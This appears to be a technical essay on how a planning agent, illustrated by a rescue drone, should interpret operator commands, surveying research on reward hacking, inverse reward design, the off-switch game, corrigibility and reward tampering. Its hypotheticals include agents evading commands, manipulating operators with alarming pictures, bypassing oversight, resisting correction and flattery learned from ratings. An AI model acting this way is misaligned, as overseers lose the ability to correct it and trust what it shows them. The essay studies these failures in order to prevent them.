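The tester can also look for the weakest evidence that changes the plan. With a bonus of 60, the drone turns back only for evidence more than 4.7 times as likely if the hiker is in A as if the hiker is not. A drone that received the walker's report as a belief turns back when the evidence is more than twice as likely. With a bonus above 80, the drone would not turn back for any evidence. If the command is a hard limit, however, the plan should keep respecting it whatever the drone finds.

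Once the tester removes the command, the drone should plan as if it had never received it but had made every observation since, so its plan may differ from the one before the command. Suppose the operator withdraws the walker's report after the footprint has turned up. The software should divide out the likelihoods of the report, which returns the probability of A to 0.86. Restoring a saved copy of the earlier belief would set the probability back to 0.6 and lose the evidence from the footprint. If the operator had set A to 0, division could not undo that. The drone has also used some battery and may now be over B, so the comparison has to start from its present position and charge.

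### Errors in hand-tuned rewards

A command that passes in one situation can fail in another, and people who write reward functions professionally often miss this. Designers of learning agents mostly work by trial and error. They choose weights, train the agent, watch what it does and adjust. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that the researchers behind all eight driving publications that described their process worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning design rewards by trial and error for an hour each.

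The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 time steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and on each step it became thirsty with probability 0.1. Participants assigned a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, would have been correct, and the available learning algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties for other things.

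Of the 30 reward functions, 25 made the right behaviour optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant chose rewards of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. Each number is a sensible grade for its state, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step. Going to the food is too risky to be worth it. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it is thirsty again.

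Booth and colleagues identify this habit of grading states one at a time as the main cause of the invalid rewards. About 83% of participants reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. An operator who clicks on B because B is important likewise grades a place without working out how often the drone will collect the reward.

The failure rates probably don't apply to commands. The participants wrote a whole reward function from scratch for a single gridworld, whereas an operator changes one number in a function that someone has already tested. She also has less time and usually can't watch a trial run first. The advice to test in layouts unlike the one on the screen still applies to commands, for example with B much farther away or with enough battery for a second visit.

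The participants also fitted their rewards to particular learning algorithms. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (rank correlation 0.07). A planner that computes the best plan exactly has no learning rate, but it does use a discount factor, so the test should use the settings that the drone will fly with.

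### When raising one reward can't lower another

A designer could skip the test if they could prove in advance that an added reward would do no harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is possible. It defines two reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and an agent can safely pursue either reward in place of the other.

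One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, its reward and the owner's form an unhackable pair. Leaving out the kitchen makes some unequal choices look equal, but never makes a worse choice look better. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms and the owner prefers the reverse.

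Such safe simplifications exist when the agent has a finite set of policies, but not when it may also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is then unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same total.

The rescue drone shows how strict this is. Suppose it can also fly home, which is worth 0. A bonus of 10 for visiting B changes the values of searching A, searching B and flying home from 48, 32 and 0 to 48, 42 and 0, so their order stays the same. But a policy that searches A with probability 0.8 and otherwise flies home is worth 38.4 under either reward. This is more than the value of searching B under the mission reward (32), but less than its value with the bonus (42). The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, and a similar policy exists for any bonus above zero. However, a planner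 that finds the best plan will still search A, so the bonus of 10 does not reduce the mission reward it earns.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable pair doesn't have to lead to harm. They suggest a looser version that ignores reversals smaller than a threshold ε. A cap on an operator's bonuses provides such a threshold. If a command carries no penalties and no policy can collect more than β in bonuses, the command can reverse the ranking of two policies only if their mission values differ by less than β. The earlier limit on the loss therefore also applies to planners that stop before finding the best plan, provided the plan they choose has at least as high a working value as π₀.

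The limit holds only when the loss is calculated using the planner's own belief. Suppose the operator had seen the footprint when she added a bonus of 17, but the drone had not. The drone would plan with a probability of 0.6 for A and fly to B. Evaluated under b\*, that choice loses 57.1 points, more than three times the bonus.

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and an environment that stays the same. A short search mission can meet these conditions if each possible history of actions and observations counts as a state. The theorems don't cover a command that changes the belief, because it doesn't change the reward function and so there is no second reward to compare. Such a command can still send the drone to the wrong area if it places too much trust in a witness.

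A reward edit can distort the objective even if it changes only a few transitions. To test a method of repairing rewards, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) built three small random problems and added a bonus to three transitions in each. The best policies under the altered rewards fell at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. The researchers sized the bonuses to do damage, so the result doesn't show how often an edit made in good faith would do similar harm.

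A tester has to cover the whole range of bonuses she might use, because on b\* the mission value can rise at one breakpoint, fall at the next and rise again. The first fall therefore doesn't establish a limit on the bonus. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns only once as a fixed stand-in reward is optimised harder. That result doesn't cover this case, because raising a bonus changes the stand-in reward itself.

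*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent for the worst true reward that is still correlated with the proxy reward. It guarantees that training converges to a policy that small changes can't improve. This guarantee doesn't give an operator an estimate of how much true reward a particular command might lose.

### Distances between reward functions

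Another approach is to measure how much a command changes the reward function and accept only small changes. The numerical difference between the old and new functions is a misleading measure. Multiplying every reward by ten can make this difference large without changing any of the agent's plans. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs makes only a small numerical difference but reverses every preference.

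*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a family of distances that avoid both errors. The calculation first replaces each reward function with a standard version, removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as those due to potentials. It then divides each standard version by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Up to constant factors, a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance means a large loss is possible.

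Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random problems with 32 states and 4 actions, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising one reward in place of the other. Two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD, had correlations of 0.778 and 0.782. However, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing EPIC's standard version exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

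The drone example is small enough for an exact calculation. The table uses the version of the distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which is halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. The drone can search A, search B or fly home, and b\* is its own belief. The third column gives the largest mission loss from switching between two policies, including random ones, when the reward with the bonus ranks the new policy at least as high as the old one.

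| Bonus for visiting B | STARC distance | Largest possible loss | Actual loss D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.16 | 15 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 16.7 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 29.3 | 16 |

The distance rises smoothly with the largest possible loss, as expected from the theory, but it doesn't reveal the breakpoint at 16. Going from 15 to 17 barely changes the distance even though the mission loses 16 points, while going from 17 to 50 more than doubles it with no further loss of points. An operator therefore can't use the distance to predict how her command will affect this flight.

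Setting a pass mark is even harder with estimated distances. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested their distance measure, which runs from 0 to 2, on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. One altered reward differed from the original only by a potential, so its true distance was 0, but its estimated distance was 0.90. A reward that added a second, less important target, much as an operator's bonus does, scored 1.26, and a random reward scored 1.38. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but a pass mark low enough to reject the second target by a clear margin would have come close to rejecting the harmless change too.

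*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) includes a distance that is zero whenever two rewards have the same best policies. It would be zero for a bonus of 10, which is closer to what the operator wants to know. But checking whether the best policies are the same requires planning with both rewards, which is the first step of the test.

### If nobody has written the mission objective down

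One could object that the test has no standard to measure against, because it scores plans by the mission objective and nobody ever writes that objective down in full. The staff who planned the Mars rovers' days found this. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method depended on a task with an exact score, and that specifying one is often hard.

A policy can also score highly on an incomplete measure while behaving badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which language models write reward functions for simulated robots. On a set of humanoid tasks that included walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers earned a similar reward with scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock on the spot. In another task, a robot that scored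 well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the simulated arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

So a good score can't prove a command harmless. But D is a difference between two plans, so anything they have in common cancels out, even if it was never written down. The mission may include keeping the crew rested and staying on good terms with the neighbours. If both flights take equally long and make equal noise, those aims don't affect the comparison. Suppose the operator favours B because a helicopter can land there, and the written part of the mission shows a 16-point drop in the chance of a find. Her command is then worth giving only if the landing site matters more to the mission than that drop. She may well think it does, and she can decide knowing how large the drop is.

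A partial test also depends on which cases the tester tries. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searched for driving scenes that would expose faults in a car's reward function. Some of the useful scenes had been rated easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

Someone still has to judge the parts of the objective that nobody has written down, and the operator is a poor judge of her own command. Other experts can compare the plans made with and without the command, without being told which is which. Ray and colleagues had each rescuer rate 21 places on the map and compared the ratings with the software's reward map. Because the same rescuer had also supplied the priorities, this check could show whether the software had interpreted them correctly, but not whether they suited the search.

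Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a way to check a reward function against someone else's judgement. An expert picks the better run from each pair of recorded runs. A score measures how well these choices match those implied by the reward function, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If an expert prefers searching A to searching B, and either to flying home, a bonus of 10 matches all three preferences and scores 1. A bonus of 17 matches two and contradicts the third, so it scores (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33.

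Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. All could see the total reward their weights gave each run, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's. The difference was significant in a one-sided test, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so its true size is very uncertain. The expert, one of the researchers, had favoured landings on the pad, which was also how the study measured success.

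The score has drawbacks for judging commands. It counts every misranked pair equally, regardless of how much the error harms the mission. A planner acts only on its top choice, but the score covers all the recorded runs, not only those the reward ranks highest. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) presents this coverage as an advantage. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the score, warns that it can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

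Experts can also miss things. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, both co-authors, largely agreed on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Their ratings of completion followed the benchmark scores closely for simple arm movements but only weakly for the patient-care and humanoid tasks. The researchers suggest the match was weaker there because video doesn't show quantities such as force. Experts who compare two drone plans should therefore see each plan's chance of a find and remaining battery as well as its route.

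Designers can also treat the written reward as incomplete from the start. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does this by taking the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants.

If no other expert is available, a cap on bonuses still limits how much a command can damage the part of the mission written into the reward function, whatever the operator intends. The cap doesn't protect anything the reward function leaves out. For example, when A and B are almost equally likely, a bonus of 5 is enough to send the drone to B, where it could arrive low over a helicopter crew that isn't in the model.

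## How literally an agent should take commands, and what it does when it expects them

Suppose the operator gives the rescue drone a bonus of 60 for visiting area B. The software can take the bonus literally, as a new objective to maximise whatever happens next, or treat it as evidence of what she wants, which she may know only roughly. Both readings send the drone to B at first, but they differ once it photographs the footprint that points to A. A literal drone still flies to B, because it scores B at 71.4 and A at 68.6.

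The operator may never have meant that. She chose 60 while looking at a situation in which any bonus above 16 would send the drone to B. Her choice shows that she preferred B there, but it is little evidence of whether a visit is worth 20 or 60 to her. If the software treats these two values as equally likely, a visit is worth 40 on average and searching B comes to 51.4. The drone should then turn back to A or, better, ask her.

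### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this kind of reasoning inverse reward design. A designer writes reward weights w̃ with some situation M in mind, and the agent tries to work out the true weights w\*. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M, and β expresses how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into probabilities for w\*. Two sets of true weights that favour the same behaviour in M stay about equally likely, even if they disagree completely about other situations.

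Inverse reward design was tested on a simulated grid called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. She doesn't think of lava, which covers 5% of the map where the robot later travels. A robot that maximises her reward literally may drive across the lava. Inverse reward design infers that her weights carry no information about lava, because no weight on lava would have changed the robot's behaviour on the map she had in mind. In the experiments, the method kept the robot out of the lava more reliably than the literal reading did. Both methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake a lava cell for a target.

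Uncertainty about the weights doesn't protect the robot by itself, because a planner that maximises the average reward behaves exactly as if the average weights were certain. The experiments therefore used a cautious planner, which scored each step by the lowest reward it would earn under any plausible weights. Such a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit. A rescue drone that planned this way might avoid the kind of ground where the hiker is lying, because nobody had thought of it when setting the reward. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions would make better use of the uncertainty. The method also needs the candidate rewards to include a reasonable approximation of the true one.

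### Obeying or inferring

An order to take a particular action can serve as evidence in the same way. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that can follow or ignore the order its human supervisor gives at each step. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. She makes mistakes, but she is more likely to order an action if it is worth more to her, as in Asmar and Kochenderfer's second formula. An obedient robot follows every order. An inferring robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

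If the inferring robot has the right model, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. Milli and colleagues prove that the best such robot obeys every order only if the human never errs. Any single order may be a mistake, but the robot can infer what the human wants from many orders together. Suppose the drone faces the same choice between two search patterns on nine missions, and the operator orders the better pattern 80% of the time. Her mistakes are independent. Obeying each order gives the better pattern 80% of the time, while following the majority of her orders gives it 98% of the time by the ninth mission. To follow the majority, the drone has to disobey about one order in five.

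The advantage can reverse if the model is wrong. Suppose the drone's reward has a single feature, the chance of finding the hiker, which is 0.48 for searching A, 0.32 for searching B and 0 for flying home. A is best if the feature's weight is positive, and flying home is best if it is negative. No weight makes B the best choice, so the drone will never follow an order to search B, however often the operator repeats it. She may well be right to want B, for example because a helicopter can land there, but the drone will treat her order as a mistake.

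Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Robots that lacked relevant features could do worse than obedient ones. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more than necessary but still benefited from inferring the human's preferences, so including too many features is better than including too few.

They also propose a way for the robot to detect that it lacks a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that order had come first. With maximum likelihood, the estimate they recommend, the answer should nearly always be yes, because almost any sensible order is the best one under some set of weights. If the answer is often no, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others. The single-feature drone would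 fail the check at the first order to search B. However, the experiments involved no people, and the simulated supervisor made only random errors. A real operator who always overrates nearby areas would mislead the robot no matter how many orders it collected.

### Waiting for permission

Obedience matters most when the order is to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the human's reward but is uncertain what that reward is.

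Let U be the action's value to her, and π(U) the probability that she allows it. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[ π(U) × U ] − max( E[U], 0 ).

Suppose the drone proposes to fly low over a campsite. The flight is worth 40 to the operator with probability 0.7, and −60 with probability 0.3, the chance that it disturbs a rescue there. She knows which value is correct. Flying at once is worth 28 − 18 = 10 on average. If the drone waits and she decides correctly, the average is 28, because she stops the harmful flights and allows the rest. The difference between these averages, Δ, is 18, so the drone has a reason to leave her in control.

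The drone has less reason to wait for the operator as she makes more mistakes. If she answers wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 18.8, which is still better than flying at once. At an error rate of 39%, the two are equal. The drone also has less reason to wait when it is more confident that the flight is good. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the flight being good, flying at once is worth 35 and waiting for an operator with a 20% error rate is worth 29.8, so it flies without waiting. If the drone models her answer as random and unrelated to the flight's value, waiting can never beat the better of its other two options.

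An agent should sometimes bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. A designer also can't secure deference just by making an agent very uncertain. In their simulations, the value of the game was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the information it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance, in which an overly uncertain robot asks so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

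The result also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about her reward. If the robot could learn about her reward elsewhere, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this assumption among the conditions for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. It also cites Carey's objection that an agent with a wrong prior about the human's values or rationality can keep resisting correction within the same framework.

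### When the operator and the agent know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that the agent sometimes does best by bypassing the human, even when she is perfectly rational.

In their example, an assistant has code that deletes files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Running modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the system, and 5 on version 2.0. Not running the code is worth 0.

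If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell from the question which code it has. A user on version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user on version 2.0 agrees. The average result is (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. If the assistant told the user which code it has, she could decide with full information, and the average would be (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2.

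Garber and colleagues prove that an agent loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything it knows. When the human lacks some of that knowledge, however, giving the human more information or the agent less can make the agent defer less often. Allowing limited communication can do the same, so a designer can't assume that showing the operator an extra message will make the agent defer more often. Their analysis assumes a single decision, a rational human, and no penalty for asking.

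*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the probability of a hazard at 0.3, so the grasp's expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would approve it. The penalty for asking is 100. If she doesn't treat the robot's question as a warning, asking won't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the stack falls.

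Suppose instead that both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question then raises her probability of a hazard to 1, and she stops the grasp. The robot puts the probability that she cares about such hazards at only 0.5, but the shared rule is still worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more on average than never asking. If a drone asks for confirmation before every flight, its question reveals nothing about the particular flight.

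Tong also considers repeated decisions. The operator can learn from accidents that the robot's fast grasps are dangerous, but this may take several rounds. Alternatively, the robot can ask only when it has found a hazard. If she takes the question into account only afterwards, the first grasp still goes ahead, but she can stop the next one after that single question. How best to combine learning from accidents with learning from questions is an open problem.

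Tong's model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an agent chooses between acting and asking, and a human chooses between trusting and overseeing. *The Oversight Game* includes the off-switch game as a special case. In its version, the agent asks because of rewards it has learned, instead of because it is uncertain about what the human wants. The designer therefore doesn't have to keep the agent uncertain, but does have to get those rewards right.

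*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference part of the objective. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of five parts: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to wait. In a one-step game, the agent therefore waits no matter how the information is divided or how irrational the human is. This is the same approach as the airspace penalty above 80, and it also requires knowing the largest possible gain in advance.

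Waiting does not guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that an agent can accept every correction and still do harm on average, and that a beneficial agent can resist correction. To prove that the five-part agent benefits people, Nayebi has to assume that the human stops it whenever continuing looks worse to her given what she knows. In the warehouse, continuing looks better to her. The truthfulness part wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent can stay silent without lying. The task reward, which ranks last, would determine whether the robot mentions the bracket.

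### For and against literal obedience

Operators can plan around a machine that does what they enter. A drone that reinterprets its orders is likely to frustrate them, as HARPS sometimes did. But literal obedience guarantees only that the drone follows a known rule, not that the operator will foresee the result. In Lavaland, the literal robot followed Alice's reward exactly, and the result would still have surprised her. Ordering a single action is less likely to surprise the operator than changing the reward, because the planner can exploit a changed reward in ways the operator didn't foresee.

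Literal obedience also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. An investigator can compare the plan with the command, whereas an inferred objective depends on estimates from many past orders, and nobody chose it. But literal obedience can also put the blame on a person who had no way of knowing better, such as the warehouse operator. Whether the agent takes commands literally or infers an objective, it would help to log the command, the software's interpretation and the evidence it had at the time.

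The most important argument for obedience is that an agent with a wrong idea of what people want will also be wrong about which orders to ignore, so its judgement is least reliable when the operator most needs it to obey. The single-feature drone shows how this happens. The objection is that obedience only helps if the operator notices the mistake and gives the right order, and people often have less information than the machines they supervise.

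The case against obedience starts from the fact that people sometimes give bad orders. A rule about who may give orders is enough to handle the toddler in the car, without any inference about the toddler's wishes. Competent operators are a harder case, because an agent can improve on their orders only if its model of their aims is good enough, and it can't use that same model to check whether it is. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

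It makes sense for the rescue drone's software to take prohibitions and orders to stop literally, from anyone entitled to give them, provided it can stop safely. It can treat a bonus as evidence, because the operator rarely has a precise number in mind, but it should ask her for one when new facts would make its decision depend on the number.

### Agents that expect commands

A planner that looks ahead may also predict which commands are coming. It can then choose its actions partly for their effect on those commands.

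Suppose the drone has two steps left. In the first it chooses a route, and in the second it searches for the hiker, unless the operator has commanded it to map a fire instead. Its present reward gives 48 for searching and nothing for mapping. The command would switch it to a reward that gives 90 for mapping. If the drone takes the direct route, the operator gives the command with probability 0.5. If it detours behind a ridge, no command can reach it, but the detour reduces its total reward by 5. It can also circle near the smoke and send her alarming pictures until she is certain to give the command, which also reduces the total by 5.

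The value of each route depends on which reward function scores the second step. For the last column of the table, suppose the fire threatens a village with probability 0.5, whatever the drone does. Mapping is then worth 90 to the operator if the village is in danger and nothing if it isn't. On the direct route she gives the command only when there is danger, but the pictures make her give it whether or not there is danger.

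| Route in the first step | Chance of the command | Value by the present reward | Value by the reward in force later | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 24 | 69 | 69 |
| Behind the ridge | 0 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Circling near the smoke | 1 | −5 | 85 | 40 |

A drone that scores the future by its present reward hides behind the ridge, because a command would stop it from searching. If it instead scores the future by the reward it will have at that time, it circles near the smoke, because mapping is an easy way to earn a lot of reward. Only the direct route is good for the operator, because it lets her decide based on the facts.

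The one-off correction for a change of reward, one of the indifference methods, would remove both incentives, so the drone would have no reason to give up 5 units of reward for either detour.

### Keeping the agent from steering its commands

The simplest remedy is to leave future commands out of the planner's model. The drone then plans as if it will be searching in the second step on any route, so the direct route is worth 48 and the others 43. It takes the direct route and replans if the command arrives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies designs of this kind. Reward tampering is when an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward instead of doing the task, as a drone would if it entered its own bonuses. In one design, the agent maximises its current reward function and ignores the prospect that the function will change.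 Under reasonable assumptions, tampering then doesn't help the agent reach its goal.

The drawback of ignoring future commands is that the drone can't prepare for them. Suppose it can keep some battery in reserve, which lowers the value of the search from 48 to 44 but raises the value of any later mapping from 50 to 90. If the operator gives the mapping command half the time, and her commands are right, keeping the reserve is worth 67 on average and using it up is worth 49. A drone that ignores future commands considers only the value of the search, so it uses up the reserve. It also gives no weight to staying within radio range, so if the route behind the ridge were slightly shorter, the drone would take it and lose contact, even with no incentive to avoid her.

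Designers can also try to protect the reward process by isolating or encrypting it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this is unlikely to keep working as agents become more capable, since they may find a way around most defences. These protections also wouldn't stop the drone from circling near the smoke, because the operator enters the mapping command herself.

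Another approach lets the agent learn its objective from people but prevents it from choosing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines two properties for this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. The drone's process is riggable, because its route changes the probability of the mapping reward from 0 to 1. A stronger property, uninfluenceability, requires that facts about the world outside the agent's control determine the correct reward, so the agent can only discover it. The process in the last column of the table is uninfluenceable, because the danger to the village determines whether mapping has any value.

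With a riggable learning process, an agent may even choose an action that is certain to lower its reward under every candidate objective, to push its learning in a convenient direction. The drone comes close to this when it circles near the smoke. Circling uses 5 points of battery whether the second step is a search or a mapping flight, but the drone does it anyway because of the command that follows.

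Uninfluenceable learning is hard to combine with an operator who gives commands mid-task. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* concludes that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to specify a lot in advance. If the agent learns by asking a parent, they have to define "asking" and "parent". For the drone, the designer would have to specify that the mapping command is evidence of danger to the village, and how much weaker that evidence is after a stream of alarming pictures. That requires a model of the operator, which brings back the problem of missing features.

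### Operators whose aims change

Uninfluenceable learning also assumes that the operator's aims are fixed. But they may change during a mission, and the drone may cause the change. After a day of looking at the drone's pictures of the fire, she may care more about the fire than she did that morning, even though she has learned nothing new about the danger.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover preferences that change. A dynamic-reward MDP has a set Θ of possible states of a person's preferences, with a reward function for each θ in Θ. The agent's actions can change θ, so an action that is good under the person's current reward function may be bad under a later one. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence when people's preferences can change.

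Choosing a standard depends on values as much as on mathematics. If the software judges by her morning preferences, it resists even well-reasoned changes of mind. If it judges by her evening preferences, it can score well by making her easier to please. Asking her which preferences to use doesn't settle the choice, because her answer may depend on when the software asks.

### Which agents have these problems

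A planner that just replans after each click doesn't try to avoid or provoke commands, because its model doesn't include future ones. It can still misread the commands it receives, even without a model of the operator. It may follow a bonus into a situation the operator never considered, as the literal drone does after the footprint, or carry out an order she would withdraw if she knew what its camera had seen.

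To hide the drone behind the ridge, the planner also needs a model in which commands can arrive with a probability that depends on what the drone does, and a reward function that scores what happens after they arrive. To let the operator switch off the drone because she may know better, the planner needs all of this and a model of how her decisions relate to what she wants.

An agent that learns from experience can pick up such habits without explicitly modeling anyone. If a designer trains the drone on its total reward over many missions, including bonuses, flights that happened to attract bonuses score higher and the drone will make more of them. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o in 2025, when OpenAI believes the thumbs-up ratings used in training encouraged flattery. Such ratings measure whether an answer pleased the user, so they can't show whether it also changed what the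 user wanted.

Researchers have already built planners that predict how people will respond to them. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) had people steer a simulated robot across a frozen lake with hidden slippery patches. The robot could carry out a person's move, block it or make a different one, and could explain why. Its planner estimated how likely each person was to comply and simulated their reactions before intervening. In a first experiment with 30 people, their preferences and the team's performance varied with how the robot intervened. In a second, with 28 people, the adaptive robot improved team performance, and people trusted it more and found it more likeable.

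Because the simulated reactions update the estimate of compliance, such a planner can consider how intervening now will affect the person's cooperation later. This was useful here because the person and the robot had the same fixed reward for reaching the goal. But the robot also misjudged some of the slippery patches, so more trust was not always better for the person. An experiment on harmful steering would have to let the robot gain from a change in the person's goal.

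In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) built an assistant that gives advice and leaves the action to the user. It infers her reward function and biases from her responses, and it can choose advice partly to learn from her reaction. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, users earned more reward with this assistant than with software that first learned their reward function and then acted for them. Letting the assistant also act on its own improved the results further but removed some safety guarantees. The simulated users' reward functions were fixed, so advice could change only their actions.

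A designer can check for steering before any command arrives by running the planner with and without future commands in its model and comparing the first steps. If the drone keeps some battery in reserve only when it expects a mapping command, it is preparing for the operator's decision. Flying behind the ridge or circling near the smoke would be steering, because the drone is trying to determine what the operator decides.

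## Showing the operator what a command will change

Suppose the operator adds a bonus of 20 for visiting area B because a helicopter can land there. The rescue drone's software could apply the bonus immediately or first show her the consequences and ask her to confirm. To decide sensibly, she needs to know the drone's beliefs and rewards, how its plan will change, how much the change will set back the mission, and how long the command will last. The software can work out most of this by running the planner with and without the bonus.

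### A confirmation screen for the drone

The screen for this bonus might look like this:

| | Without the command | With the command |
|---|---|---|
| Where the hiker may be | A 60%, B 40% | No change |
| What earns a reward | Finding the hiker: 100 | Finding the hiker: 100; visiting B: 20 |
| Plan | Search A | Search B |
| Chance of finding the hiker | 48% | 32% |
| What would send the drone back to A | – | A bonus below 16, or a probability for A above 62.5% |
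| When the command ends | – | 15:00, or when the drone lands |

The row for the chance of a find leaves out the bonus because including it would hide the loss. If the software estimates these chances from simulated flights, the screen should also show the margin of error.

The next row shows how easily the plan could change again. With a bonus of 20, the drone turns back if it finds a clue more than 1.11 times as likely when the hiker is in A as when he is in B. An operator who needs the drone at the landing site whatever it finds can see that this bonus is too small.

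The screen calculates the chance of a find from the drone's belief, so it should also prompt her for anything she knows about the hiker's location that the map doesn't show. She may have clicked on B because the walker had just phoned. Once she enters the call as a report, the probability of B rises to 67% and the drone flies there without any bonus. Both columns then show the same plan, and she can cancel the bonus.

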